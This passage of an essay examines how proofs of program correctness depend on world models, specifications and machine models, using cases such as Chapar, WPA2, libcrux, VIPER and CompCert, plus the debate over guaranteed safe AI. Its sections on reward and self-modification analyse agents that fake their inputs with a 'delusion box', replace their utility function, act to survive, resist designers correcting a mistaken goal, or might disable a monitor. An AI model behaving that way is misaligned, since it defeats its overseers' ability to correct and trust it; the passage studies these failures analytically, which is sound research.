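One of Chapar's bugs shows how a correct proof can rest on a false assumption. Chapar is supposed to provide causal consistency, meaning that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. If one user posts a question and another answers it, nobody should see the answer without the question.

Each server holds its own copy of the data and sends its changes to the others. Every change comes with a list of the earlier changes it depends on. A server that receives a change waits until it has applied everything on the list, and only then applies the change itself. The test that Fonseca and colleagues constructed involves three users on different servers:

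1. User A stores the value "NA" under a key, then replaces it with "Request".
2. User B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key.
3. User C's server receives all three changes and applies them in the right order.
4. The network delivers a second copy of A's first change to C's server. Everything the change depends on is already in place, so the server applies it again and overwrites "Request" with "NA".
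5. User C reads both keys and finds "Reply" and "NA". The answer is there, but the question is gone.

Chapar's rule for applying changes works if every packet arrives exactly once. MIT's lecture notes on the study, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, state that the proof of Chapar's protocol assumed a network without duplicates. But the servers communicated through UDP, a simple internet protocol that can duplicate, lose and reorder packets, so the assumption was false.

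Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency holds as long as the network has the properties the proof explicitly assumes. They were right, but their reply shows that writing an assumption down does not ensure that anyone checks it. Some of the repairs they suggested would replace UDP to make the original assumption true. Others would model an unreliable network, which would widen M and require the proof to cover a protocol that recognises and discards changes it has already applied.

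In 2026, Lim and two colleagues reported bugs in every implementation they had tested of Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. They work at Antithesis, which sells software testing and so has a commercial interest in such findings. Raft itself has a machine-checked proof, which assumes that each server finishes one operation before it starts the next. To save time, HashiCorp's widely used implementation handled one type of message in parallel with other work. As a result, servers that should have been identical could apply different commands, and two of them could each win the same election for leader. Unlike Fonseca's three systems, these implementations did not come with proofs of their own code, so the case shows only what happens when programmers rely on a proof about a protocol without preserving its assumptions.

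### Two security protocols

Security proofs are a severe test of a world model because attackers look for whatever the model leaves out. Two well-known protocols failed because of such omissions.

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol in 1978 that lets two parties confirm each other's identity over a network. Each party sends the other a fresh random number, encrypted so that only the intended recipient can read it. In *A Logic of Authentication* (1989), Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham introduced what is now called BAN logic, a system for reasoning about such protocols. They used it to derive that both parties end up sharing the two numbers as secrets. They also stated that they did not try to deal with untrustworthy participants.

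In 1995, Gavin Lowe described an attack by such a participant. If Alice starts a conversation with someone dishonest, that person can use her messages in a second conversation to convince Bob that he is talking to Alice, without breaking the encryption. The derivation did establish that the protocol works among participants who follow its rules and keep their secrets. That may have been a reasonable model of a network within one organisation, but it was a poor model of the internet. Lowe repaired the protocol by adding the responder's name to one of the messages. He then checked the corrected version by computer against a model in which the attacker can also be a participant. In this case, it was possible to widen M to include the missing attacker and still prove something useful.

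The other protocol is the handshake in which a device and an access point agree on a new encryption key under WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. Changhua He and colleagues proved in 2005 that the key stays secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017) that an attacker could still decrypt traffic and, in some configurations, forge it.

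Both proven properties still held during the attack. The flaw was in what happened after the two sides had agreed on the key. WPA2 numbers the packets it encrypts, and the encryption is secure only if no number is used twice with the same key. Because wireless messages often get lost, the standard allowed the access point to repeat part of the handshake. A device that received the repeated message installed the same key again and restarted the numbering. The formal model did not include installing the key, so the proof could not rule out installing it twice. Software updates fixed the problem by preventing devices from reinstalling a key already in use.

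### Can anyone build adequate world models for AI?

The cases so far involve networks and protocols, which engineers designed and understand well. Researchers disagree about whether the same approach could work for an AI system that acts in the wider world. Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", in which a verifier would have to show, relative to a world model, that an AI system meets a safety specification, or at least that the probability of a violation is below some limit. The aim is safety rather than improvement, but the guarantee, like a self-modification proof, depends on the world model being true.

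They rank world models by how much safety each would provide. At Level 1, the model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. At Level 3, human experts have audited the whole model, and at Level 4 there is a proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world, which makes M as wide as it can be. One system may combine levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a less rigorous one of the people around it.

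Where prediction is too hard, they recommend that the model specify a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set. They suggest this especially for humans, since an accurate and understandable model of human behaviour would itself amount to a very advanced AI.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that formal verification can produce strong guarantees of AI safety soon. He points out that the engineers of the Perseverance Mars lander used it to rule out certain software faults but proved nothing about the physical landing. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, about half of which have failed.

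Dickson expects the difficulty to be much greater for the threats that worry AI researchers most. He argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating its effects on the human body over years. In 2022, the leading simulation of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulator would need accurate data about the body being simulated. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly said that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

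Part of the disagreement is about what the proposal claims. Dickson takes its supporters to promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification may contain probabilities, so that the guarantee is a limit on the risk of harm. This is a fair correction, but a proven limit of 1% depends on the world model being true just as much as a limit of zero.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, replies directly to the objection about the world model. Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model has to be accurate rather than exact. For example, a model that places a temperature below 50 degrees is accurate if the temperature is 20, and that may be all the proof needs. Using such a model also reduces the need for complete data about the starting conditions. In the terms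 used here, Ammann advises making M wide enough to contain the truth.

Ammann suggests screening viruses by asking only whether any of their proteins could help them enter human cells. The screen would reject every virus for which it could not rule this out, including some useful gene therapies. This question is much easier to answer than Dickson's, but it is narrower. Dickson had mentioned that a DNA sequence might do harm after someone inserts it into human cells by gene editing, and a model of how viruses enter cells omits that possibility.

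In a comment on Ammann's reply, Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests a proof that avoids the biology. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that a DNA synthesis machine can't produce anything else. Such a proof looks far more achievable, but it wouldn't establish whether the permitted sequences are safe, which the board would still have to judge.

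Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that good enough models must be possible, because an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require it to predict the world well. But a guarantee needs a model that covers everything that might go wrong, while a plan can succeed if the predictions are good along the one path the planner has chosen, particularly if the planner can correct mistakes on the way. A model that serves an AI system well may also be impossible for people to audit. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility when the model includes people.

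They add that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, since people can test an explicit assumption. But Chapar's assumption about the network was also explicit, and only outsiders noticed that it was false.

Both sides see some value in monitoring. Ammann proposes that a monitor compare what the system observes with what the model predicts, and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two diverge. Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. It would still be useful, because the guarantee depends on the model being true, and a monitor checks that. But the monitor can check only after the new program has started to act, and it helps only if the damage is still reversible. If a program rewrites itself, the old version must also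 still exist, and the new one must be unable to disable the monitor. The Gödel machine guarantees neither, since a rewrite may overwrite all of its software.

The two sides disagree less about where the method could work. Ammann considers it unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, and expects it to suit electricity grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite such well-understood domains to argue that the method is feasible, but cite advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. He calls the programme "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration.

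### Where the work stands in 2026

The largest attempt to provide one is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British research agency ARIA. It originally aimed to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, but ARIA cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

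According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the programme then also dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Projects from the first round continue. One team has interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of its supply chains. Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as director, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

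ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of defending computer systems, not to any failure to build world models. But its first demonstrations will come from software, where the environment is easiest to describe. They will be good evidence of how easily AI can produce proofs, but much weaker evidence of whether anyone can model a hospital or an economy well enough to prove things about it.

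The programme still intends to attempt such models. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, lists climate, epidemics and the economy among the later applications. It suggests that for these it may be necessary to verify that a model is consistent rather than correct. That would be a useful check on a scientific model, but it would not support a proof that a self-modification is beneficial, because a consistent model can still be false.

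## The assumption that the utility function is the one wanted

A program with a completely accurate world model can still prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial if its utility function ranks outcomes differently from the people it serves. An observation can expose a false world model by contradicting one of its predictions. A utility function defines what counts as better and makes no predictions, so the only way to find a mistake in it is to compare it with what those people want.

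Specifications of ordinary programs have the same weakness, and there is far more experience with them than with formal utility functions.

### Too weak, wrong or vacuous

A specification for a sorting program has to require that no number in the output is larger than the one after it, and that each number appears in the output exactly as often as in the input. A first attempt might include only the first requirement, which a program that always returns an empty list satisfies. If the specification also required the same numbers to appear in the input and the output, but not equally often, a program could still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3.

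A specification is wrong if it excludes a result that users want. For example, if it requires each number to be smaller than the next, rather than no larger than the next, it excludes the correct output 1, 3, 3.

A specification is vacuous if its conditions never hold. Suppose the ordering requirement is mistakenly written to apply only to positions i and j where i comes before j and j comes before i. No such positions exist, so every program satisfies the requirement.

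Utility functions can have the same faults. Take the program that looks up customer records:

- If its utility function counts only comparisons saved, it is too weak. The program can prove that it should answer "absent" to every request, which takes no comparisons at all.
- If the designer gets a sign wrong and the function rewards comparisons, the program can prove that it should scan the table twice.
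- If the function gives credit only for lookups that take fewer than zero comparisons, utility is always 0. No rewrite is then a strict improvement, so the ordinary target theorem never allows one. But Schmidhuber's relaxed version, which asks only that a rewrite not make things worse, allows every rewrite, including one that erases the software.

A wrong specification often comes to light when someone tries to verify a correct program against it and the proof fails. A weak or vacuous specification makes the proof easier, so it is less likely to be caught this way. One way to find such errors is to try to verify a deliberately faulty program, as Fonseca and colleagues did when they switched off IronFleet's filter for repeated requests.

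When a programmer writes code and its specification separately, a disagreement between them signals a possible mistake in one or the other. A program that searches for its own rewrites lacks this check. A Gödel machine, for example, accepts any rewrite that provably scores higher on its utility function, and there is no second description of the goal that could reveal a mistake in that function.

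### Naur's text formatter

In 1969, the computer scientist Peter Naur published a short text-formatting program and an argument that it was correct. Its input was words separated by blanks or line breaks. The program had to break lines only at those points, fill each line as far as possible and keep every line within a maximum length.

A reviewer, Leavenworth, pointed out in 1970 that the output usually began with an unwanted blank. Ralph London found three more errors in 1971, one of which prevented the program from stopping unless it met a word too long for a line. He published a corrected version with a proof. In *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection* (1975), John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart reported three errors that London had not noticed. For example, the program lost the last word of the text unless a blank or a line break followed it. Running the program would have exposed several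 of the seven errors.

Naur's argument was informal, and a modern proof checker would have rejected any attempt to prove that this program met its requirements, but it would not have corrected the requirements themselves. No output can satisfy all the requirements if the text contains a word longer than the maximum line length. The requirements also do not specify what should happen to several blanks in a row. Goodenough and Gerhart wrote a much longer specification to close such gaps, and in 1985 Bertrand Meyer published a list of faults in that specification.

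### Thirteen flaws in two cryptographic libraries

A recent dispute about verified cryptography shows how specification errors survive even when people use modern proof tools. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) examined libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries from the company Cryspen. Libcrux implements ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures, both meant to withstand quantum computers. Cryspen has verified parts of libcrux against specifications in F*, a language for writing programs and proofs.

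Kobeissi lists thirteen vulnerabilities, eleven of them new. Nine were in code that nobody had verified. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) describes most of these in detail:

| Flaw in unverified code | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A substitute for a missing processor instruction received the wrong arguments | The same seed produced different keys and signatures on different machines |
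| Versions for different processors handled byte order differently | Decryption failures in the messaging app Signal |
| hpke-rs did not check for a shared secret of zero | An attacker could make keys predictable |
| A message counter in hpke-rs was too small and could restart at zero | Repeated numbers could expose message contents |
| One signature scheme lacked a standard form for signatures | Someone without the key could derive a second valid signature from a first |
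| Key generation altered the random seed too early | The number of possible keys fell from 2²⁵⁶ to 2²⁵¹ |
| A wrapper discarded an error reported by verified code | A malformed message crashed the program |
| The ML-DSA verifier compared a value with the wrong limit | The check could never fail |
| The ML-DSA verifier checked an earlier count in place of the current one | It could accept malformed signatures |

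Working code has contained a check that could never fail. In one version of ML-DSA, the numbers in a signature must stay below 524,092. The code instead compared them with 1,048,380, which they could never reach because the encoding cannot represent anything above 524,288.

The other four flaws were in specifications and proofs:

- The ML-KEM specification used a wrong constant for decompression.
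- It also added two polynomials written in different representations, without first converting one of them.
- A statement used in an ML-KEM proof claimed that values from 0 to 4,095 fit in a single bit.
- The ML-DSA specification defined multiplication so that it squared the first number and ignored the second.

The first of these is the easiest to follow. ML-KEM calculates with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328. To shorten its messages, it compresses each number to d bits, and the recipient decompresses the result by multiplying it by 3,329/2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) explains how the specification got the rounding wrong:

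1. Integer division on a computer discards the remainder, so it rounds down. To round to the nearest whole number, a program first adds half the divisor.
2. Compression divides by 3,329, so the correct amount to add is 1,664.
3. Decompression divides by 2ᵈ, so the correct amount is half of that. For d = 4, it is 8.
4. The specification added 1,664 in both cases. For d = 4 and a compressed value of 1, it gave (3,329 + 1,664)/16, which rounds down to 312. The correct result is (3,329 + 8)/16, which rounds down to 208.

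For d = 1, ML-KEM should represent the message bits 0 and 1 by the numbers 0 and 1,665. The specification turned a 0 into 832, halfway between them. Since encryption adds small random errors to these numbers, a recipient could not have reliably told which bit the sender meant. Symbolic Software's statement that the specification and the standard disagree on every input is slightly too strong, because for d = 11 both turn 0 into 0.

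Cryspen's program used the correct constant, so an attempt to prove that it matched the specification would have failed and exposed the error, which had been there since the first version of the file in August 2024. Nobody saw such a failure because the build system listed the relevant module as "admitted", so F* accepted its statements without checking them. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the module as verified. Checking the proofs in full would also have exposed the missing conversion and the false statement about single bits.

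It would not have exposed the faulty multiplication. According to Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026), a setting hid the definition of multiplication from the solver, the program that searches for proofs. The solver used a few unproved axioms instead, such as that any number times zero is zero. The definition contradicts these axioms because it makes 1 times 0 equal 1.

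Symbolic Software concludes that the solver would accept incorrect code as correct. This seems too strong, because the axioms Symbolic Software describes are true of ordinary multiplication and the processor multiplies correctly. As long as the definition stays hidden, proofs from those axioms are about the right operation. If a later proof used both the definition and the axioms, it could prove anything.

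### Cryspen's reply and the comparison with Amazon

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied in February 2026, after the first findings, with *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He emphasises that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, and that users must also trust the compiler, the proof tools and the system libraries. He says bugs in verified projects have repeatedly appeared in the unverified parts, while large verified components stayed free of them.

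His main example is HACL*, an older cryptographic library with 245,000 lines of verified F* code. In nine years of use, its developers twice found bugs in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. That is a low number for a library of this size, but it includes only the errors that someone noticed.

Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of libcrux. Symbolic Software published the first three specification and proof errors on the same day. His statement is still literally true, since none of the errors made the running program wrong. But he added that every change had to pass verification of all the code before Cryspen accepted it, and Symbolic Software found no automated run with checking turned on for the slowest modules.

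Symbolic Software says that Cryspen closed four proposed fixes, blocked the company's access to its repositories and later applied the fixes itself. Cryspen corrected the two verifier faults in March and credited their discoverer. Kobeissi's company sells security audits and has since released a competitor to hpke-rs, so it has an interest in the outcome. Anyone can easily check the specification errors by redoing the arithmetic.

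Kobeissi also compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how systematically they documented what their proofs covered and in whether they ran the proofs automatically after each change.

Slides by Amazon Web Services (2026) are an example of such documentation. They list 384 proofs about the C code in the company's implementations of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These proofs cover memory safety and type safety. Another 63 proofs, about assembly code, also cover functional correctness, meaning that the code computes the right result. The specification for the C code is weak enough that a function can satisfy it and still compute the wrong number. Because the slides list what each set of proofs covers, users know that they need other evidence that the C code computes the right result.

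### Specifications written by AI

A program that improves itself over many tasks would probably have to formalise new goals without a person writing each one. In 2025, several groups measured how well AI models do this.

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) tested models on 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best model in its first evaluation, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks but a correct specification for only 51.0%. A specification counted as correct if it was neither too weak nor too strict. Later models probably do better, but the comparison is still informative because the model was worse at stating what a program should do than at writing the program.

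*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) examined a popular set of 488 mathematics problems, each given in both English and Lean. The two versions differed in more than half of the problems, and some Lean versions were simpler than the original. When models had to translate each problem into Lean and then prove it, the best combination of models solved about 36%. Published success rates for the separate steps were 97% for translation and 69% for proof, which would give about 67% overall if errors in the two steps were independent.

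People wrote many of those faulty formal statements, so the problem is not specific to AI. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ReForm*, had experts check 859 human-written formalisations and found that up to 38.5% of those in a collection missed the meaning of the original. None of these figures gives an error rate for utility functions. An expert can check a formalised mathematics problem against the agreed meaning of the English version, but there is often no agreed account of what people want from a program.

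### When the reward is the goal

Schmidhuber's usual utility function adds up rewards that reach the machine as inputs, so the designers don't have to write down the goal in detail. They only have to arrange for the right inputs to arrive. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments, which he calls uninteresting, a machine maximises its reward by becoming dumb. If the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action for ever, as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its slower software, including the proof searcher.

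The deletion is an improvement by the machine's utility function, since software it will never need again only takes up time. Whether its designers would agree depends on what the repeated action is. Suppose they give a cleaning robot a reward whenever a sensor detects a white floor, and the robot can hold a sheet of white paper in front of the sensor. All its axioms may be true, including one that describes the effect of the paper. The robot can then prove that it should hold up the paper permanently and erase everything it has stored about cleaning.

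In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau (2011) gave this problem a general form. They imagined a "delusion box", a device through which an agent can replace the inputs from its environment with any others. They compared four kinds of idealised agent:

- A reinforcement-learning agent maximises the reward in its inputs. With the box, it can set the reward to the maximum.
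- A goal-seeking agent tries to obtain inputs that show it has reached its goal, and it can produce those inputs itself.
- A prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its inputs correctly, which is easy if it chooses them.
- A knowledge-seeking agent looks for inputs that tell it something new about its environment. Inputs it has written itself tell it nothing.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved entirely as expected. In a second version, the environment could also read and overwrite the agent's code. Under reasonable circumstances, the reinforcement-learning agent then behaved exactly like an agent whose only task was to survive. This makes sense because an agent that already receives the maximum reward can lose it only if something damages the code that collects it.

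A designer who wants clean floors gains little from a knowledge-seeking agent. Bill Hibbard proposed another remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent infers a model of the environment from its inputs, and its utility function applies to that model instead of the inputs. For the cleaning robot, utility would depend on the floor, and the robot's model would show that the paper leaves the floor dirty.

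This makes premise 2 depend on premise 1. Hibbard concedes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the agent needs an accurate model, and adds that an agent without one will fail in simpler ways anyway, like a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. But the designers also have to identify the floor within a model the agent has learned, and a mistake there could bring back the original problem.

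### Which agents keep their utility function

An agent that can rewrite itself can reach high utility even more directly than with the delusion box, by replacing its utility function with one that is always at its maximum. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out which kinds of agent would do this.

In their model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the policy or the utility function that the agent will use from the next step. A policy is a rule that selects an action for every possible history. The utility function in force at step t, uₜ, assigns each history so far a number between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ below 1 gives later steps less weight. They define three ways to value an action at step t, each a sum over all steps k from t onwards:

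- **Hedonistic:** the expected sum of γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁, predicted as if the current policy stayed in force
- **Ignorant:** the expected sum of γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ, predicted in the same way
- **Realistic:** the expected sum of γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ, predicted with the policies that will actually be in force

A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that time, while ignorant and realistic agents use their present one. Only the realistic agent takes into account that it will act differently once modified.

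Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess program that discovers it can use a bug in its text interface to replace its utility function with the constant 1. Suppose that γ is 0.9, so the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10. Suppose also that the program earns an average of 0.5 per move while it tries to win, and nothing by the original utility function once it stops.

| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it | Choice |
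|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 | Keeps it |

The realistic agent still gets 0.5 from the move it makes during the replacement, but nothing from later moves. The ignorant agent sees no difference, so it may damage itself by accident.

Their main theorem is about realistic agents. If the initial policy is optimal by the realistic measure, every policy the agent later adopts chooses actions that are as good as the initial policy's by the original utility function. The proof goes step by step through time. Suppose an agent that had acted optimally so far adopted a policy that would act badly after some possible input. The agent's beliefs give every input a positive probability, so keeping the initial policy would have had a strictly higher expected value. The agent would therefore not have been acting optimally,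 which contradicts the assumption.

Hibbard had already proved that some optimal policy never modifies itself. The newer theorem is stronger because it covers all optimal policies, including those that choose at random between equally good actions.

The Gödel machine's target theorem also uses the present utility function and predicts what the new software will actually do, so it values rewrites realistically. But the theorem by Everitt and colleagues rests on assumptions that no working program satisfies in full:

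- The initial policy is already optimal. It follows that no modification can raise expected utility, so the theorem establishes only that modifications do no harm.
- The agent knows which of its actions modify it, and how.
- Neither the environment's responses nor the utility function depends on modifications as such. They depend only on what the agent does in the world.
- Nobody else modifies the agent.

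The expected values also come from the agent's own beliefs, which may be false. The theorem covers changes to the agent but not changes to its inputs. Everitt and colleagues point out that the realistic chess program might still alter the chessboard program so that it reports wins that never happened. A realistic agent whose utility depends only on its inputs would therefore still use the delusion box.

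### Preserved mistakes

Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the initial utility function and tacitly assume that it captures what people want. If it does not, a realistic agent preserves the error. They list three cases in which this matters:

- The designers discover a mistake in the utility function and try to correct it. The agent resists, because by its present function the correction would lead to worse results.
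- The designers intend the utility function to change as the agent learns what people want. The agent prefers to turn itself into one that no longer learns.
- The designers make the agent try unfamiliar actions so that it can correct its beliefs. Trying them lowers expected utility, so the agent may remove the requirement.

A utility function can avoid the second problem if it specifies from the start how evidence about people's wishes affects the ranking of outcomes. The function then stays fixed while learning changes the agent's beliefs about which outcomes rank highest, and the agent has no reason to stop learning. But someone has to specify which evidence counts and how to interpret it, and a mistake in that specification is as permanent as any other mistake in the utility function.

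A proof gate can block the correction of a mistaken utility function. Once the lookup program that counts only comparisons has installed the rule of answering "absent" to every request, an engineer may offer it a rewrite that restores binary search and adds a penalty for wrong answers. The rewrite adds up to 20 comparisons per lookup and has no benefit under the present utility function. The target theorem is therefore false, and a gate with true axioms and a sound checker correctly rejects the repair.

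## The assumption that the program runs as its model says

A proof about a rewrite treats the new code as a mathematical object. But the rewrite is an improvement only if a physical machine executes the code as the proof assumes. In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer argued that, for this reason, a proof cannot guarantee how a program will perform.

### Fetzer's argument

Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, distinguished algorithms from programs. An algorithm is a logical structure. A program, as he used the word, is a cause, since a machine that runs it behaves in a certain way as a result. His argument has three steps:

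1. A deductive proof can establish a conclusion with certainty only if the conclusion is about abstract objects, such as numbers or algorithms.
2. A running program is part of a physical system. People can learn how physical systems behave only from experience, which never provides certainty.
3. So no proof can guarantee what a machine will do when it runs a program.

Fetzer's main target was Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification. Hoare had called programming an exact science because people can in principle deduce from a program's text what will happen when it runs. His full sentence, quoted in the University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?*, includes the words "in any given environment", which critics often left out. Hoare also wrote that once people had established with mathematical certainty that the program, the compiler and the hardware were correct, only the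 reliability of the electronics would limit confidence in the program's results. By Fetzer's second step, nobody can establish with mathematical certainty that hardware is correct.

In a letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight other researchers (1989) called the paper "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and denied that anyone in the field promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered by distinguishing absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but is not conclusive. He objected to people pursuing relative verification in the belief that it was absolute.

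His answer also mentions cruise missiles that can reprogram themselves on the way to their targets. He wrote that the only way to verify such programs would be to establish their correctness as they are constructed, and he challenged his critics to demonstrate this in flight. A proof gate does essentially this, although its proofs would still be about a model of the missile's computer.

The logician Jon Barwise took a middle position in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He pointed out that in all applied mathematics, a theorem is true of the world if its axioms are, or to the extent that the model fits, and usually nobody can prove that this condition holds. Engineers still rely on such theorems every day. Barwise thought models of computers were better than most, because people build computers and understand how programs act on them. He was much less confident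 about proofs covering a whole system, which also need a model of its surroundings and users.

Ladkin (2019) gives a shorter reply in *Fetzer*. If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", a single inference proves that any program satisfies it, including one running on real hardware. This refutes the literal claim that verification is impossible. But such a specification excludes no behavior, so the proof gives no information about what the program will do.

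Fetzer was right that a proof alone cannot establish how a machine will behave. His conclusion does not undermine the guarantee examined here, because that guarantee takes the machine model as a premise. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, similarly writes that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes all testing unnecessary. The argument does not show how often machine models are wrong, or in which parts.

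### What Cohn proved about VIPER

Engineers at a British Ministry of Defence laboratory designed the VIPER microprocessor for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plants. They kept its instruction set very small and left out ordinary interrupts to make it easier to verify. Companies advertised the chips as verified. Avra Cohn, who had carried out the machine-checked proofs at Cambridge, explained in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) how much less the proofs covered than the advertising implied.

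The designers had described VIPER at several levels of detail:

| Level | What it describes | What Cohn reported |
|---|---|---|
| Top level | How each instruction changes the memory and the visible registers | The standard for the levels below |
| Major states | The sequence of events that carries out each instruction | Proved to match the top level |
| Block model | Units such as the decoder, the arithmetic unit and the memory | Behaviour derived, but comparison with the top level unfinished |
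| Gates | The logic circuits | Checked by simulation, with no formal proof |

The finished proof for the major states did not involve any arithmetic. Both levels used the same formal expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof would have succeeded whatever that expression computed. The top-level specification also did not describe what happens when an operator resets the chip or when a memory failure makes it time out, so no proof against it could establish that VIPER handles those events safely.

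One advertisement claimed "a proof that the chip conforms to" the formal specification. Another stated that the gate-level design had been proven correct, which Cohn said could be called a false claim. She also found minor errors in the top two levels, but the manufactured chips did not have them. The manufacturers had apparently worked from different documents, so a proof about Cohn's documents was weak evidence about the chips.

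The designers had drawn part of the block model as a diagram, which caused a further problem. When Cohn first translated the diagram into logic, she accidentally swapped the names of two lines. She derived plausible results from the faulty version, and later found the mistake only through unsystematic inspection.

Cohn concluded that verification always compares two descriptions. One may misrepresent what the designers intended, and the other may misrepresent the device.

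### Whole numbers and machine integers

Binary search halves the sum of two positions, and the result of that step depends on how the machine does arithmetic. Jon Bentley published a binary search in *Programming Pearls* (1986) with a proof that treated this step as computing an ordinary average. Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that the program was wrong. Bloch's own version in the standard Java library had the same fault, which went unnoticed for about nine years until it broke someone's program.

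An ordinary Java integer has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, which is 2,147,483,647. A sum above this limit wraps round to a negative number. Suppose a table has 1,500,000,000 entries, numbered from 0, and the program is looking for one near the end:

1. It first checks position 749,999,999 and discards everything up to that point.
2. It then adds 750,000,000 and 1,499,999,999. The true sum, 2,249,999,999, is too large, so the machine stores 2,249,999,999 − 2³², which is −2,044,967,297.
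3. Half of this is −1,022,483,648, which is not a position in the table. A Java program stops with an error, while the result in C is unpredictable.

The fault can appear only in tables with at least 2³⁰ (about a billion) entries, so it cannot affect the lookup program with its million records. But a proof about ordinary whole numbers would allow the same rewrite for a table of any size.

A correct version adds half the difference between the two positions to the lower one, so no intermediate result exceeds the higher position. For C and C++, Bloch originally proposed a different repair that relied on the result of an overflowing sum, which the C standard leaves undefined. A reader pointed this out, and the article now has a corrected version.

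Bloch concludes that programmers must test their programs as well as prove them correct. Bentley had tested his, but at a time when an array of a billion entries was inconceivable. A proof with axioms for 32-bit integers would have been more effective, because it would have failed at the faulty line. This part of the machine model is comparatively easy to repair, since the limits of machine integers are few and exactly known.

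### Random tests of a verified compiler

A proof about source code also depends on the compiler that translates the code into machine instructions. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions, and compared the results. If two results differed, at least one compiler had translated the program incorrectly. In three years they reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

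One of these compilers was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that most of its stages preserve the meaning of the program. Its errors were not spread evenly:

| Part of CompCert | Role in the proof | Wrong-code errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Front end, which interprets the C source | Partly unverified | Six, all in unverified code |
| Middle end, which optimises the program | Verified | None |
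| Formal description of the PowerPC processor | Assumed to be correct | Two |

One of the front-end errors occurred when comparing −1 with a number that is always 0 or 1. The correct answer is that −1 is smaller, but CompCert compared them as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295, and got the opposite answer.

Both PowerPC errors came from a limit missing from the formal description. One type of instruction has a 16-bit field for an offset, which can't hold anything below −32,768, but the description allowed any number. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction with an offset of −44,432, which would have been correct on a processor with a wider field. The assembler, which turns such instructions into binary code, rejected it.

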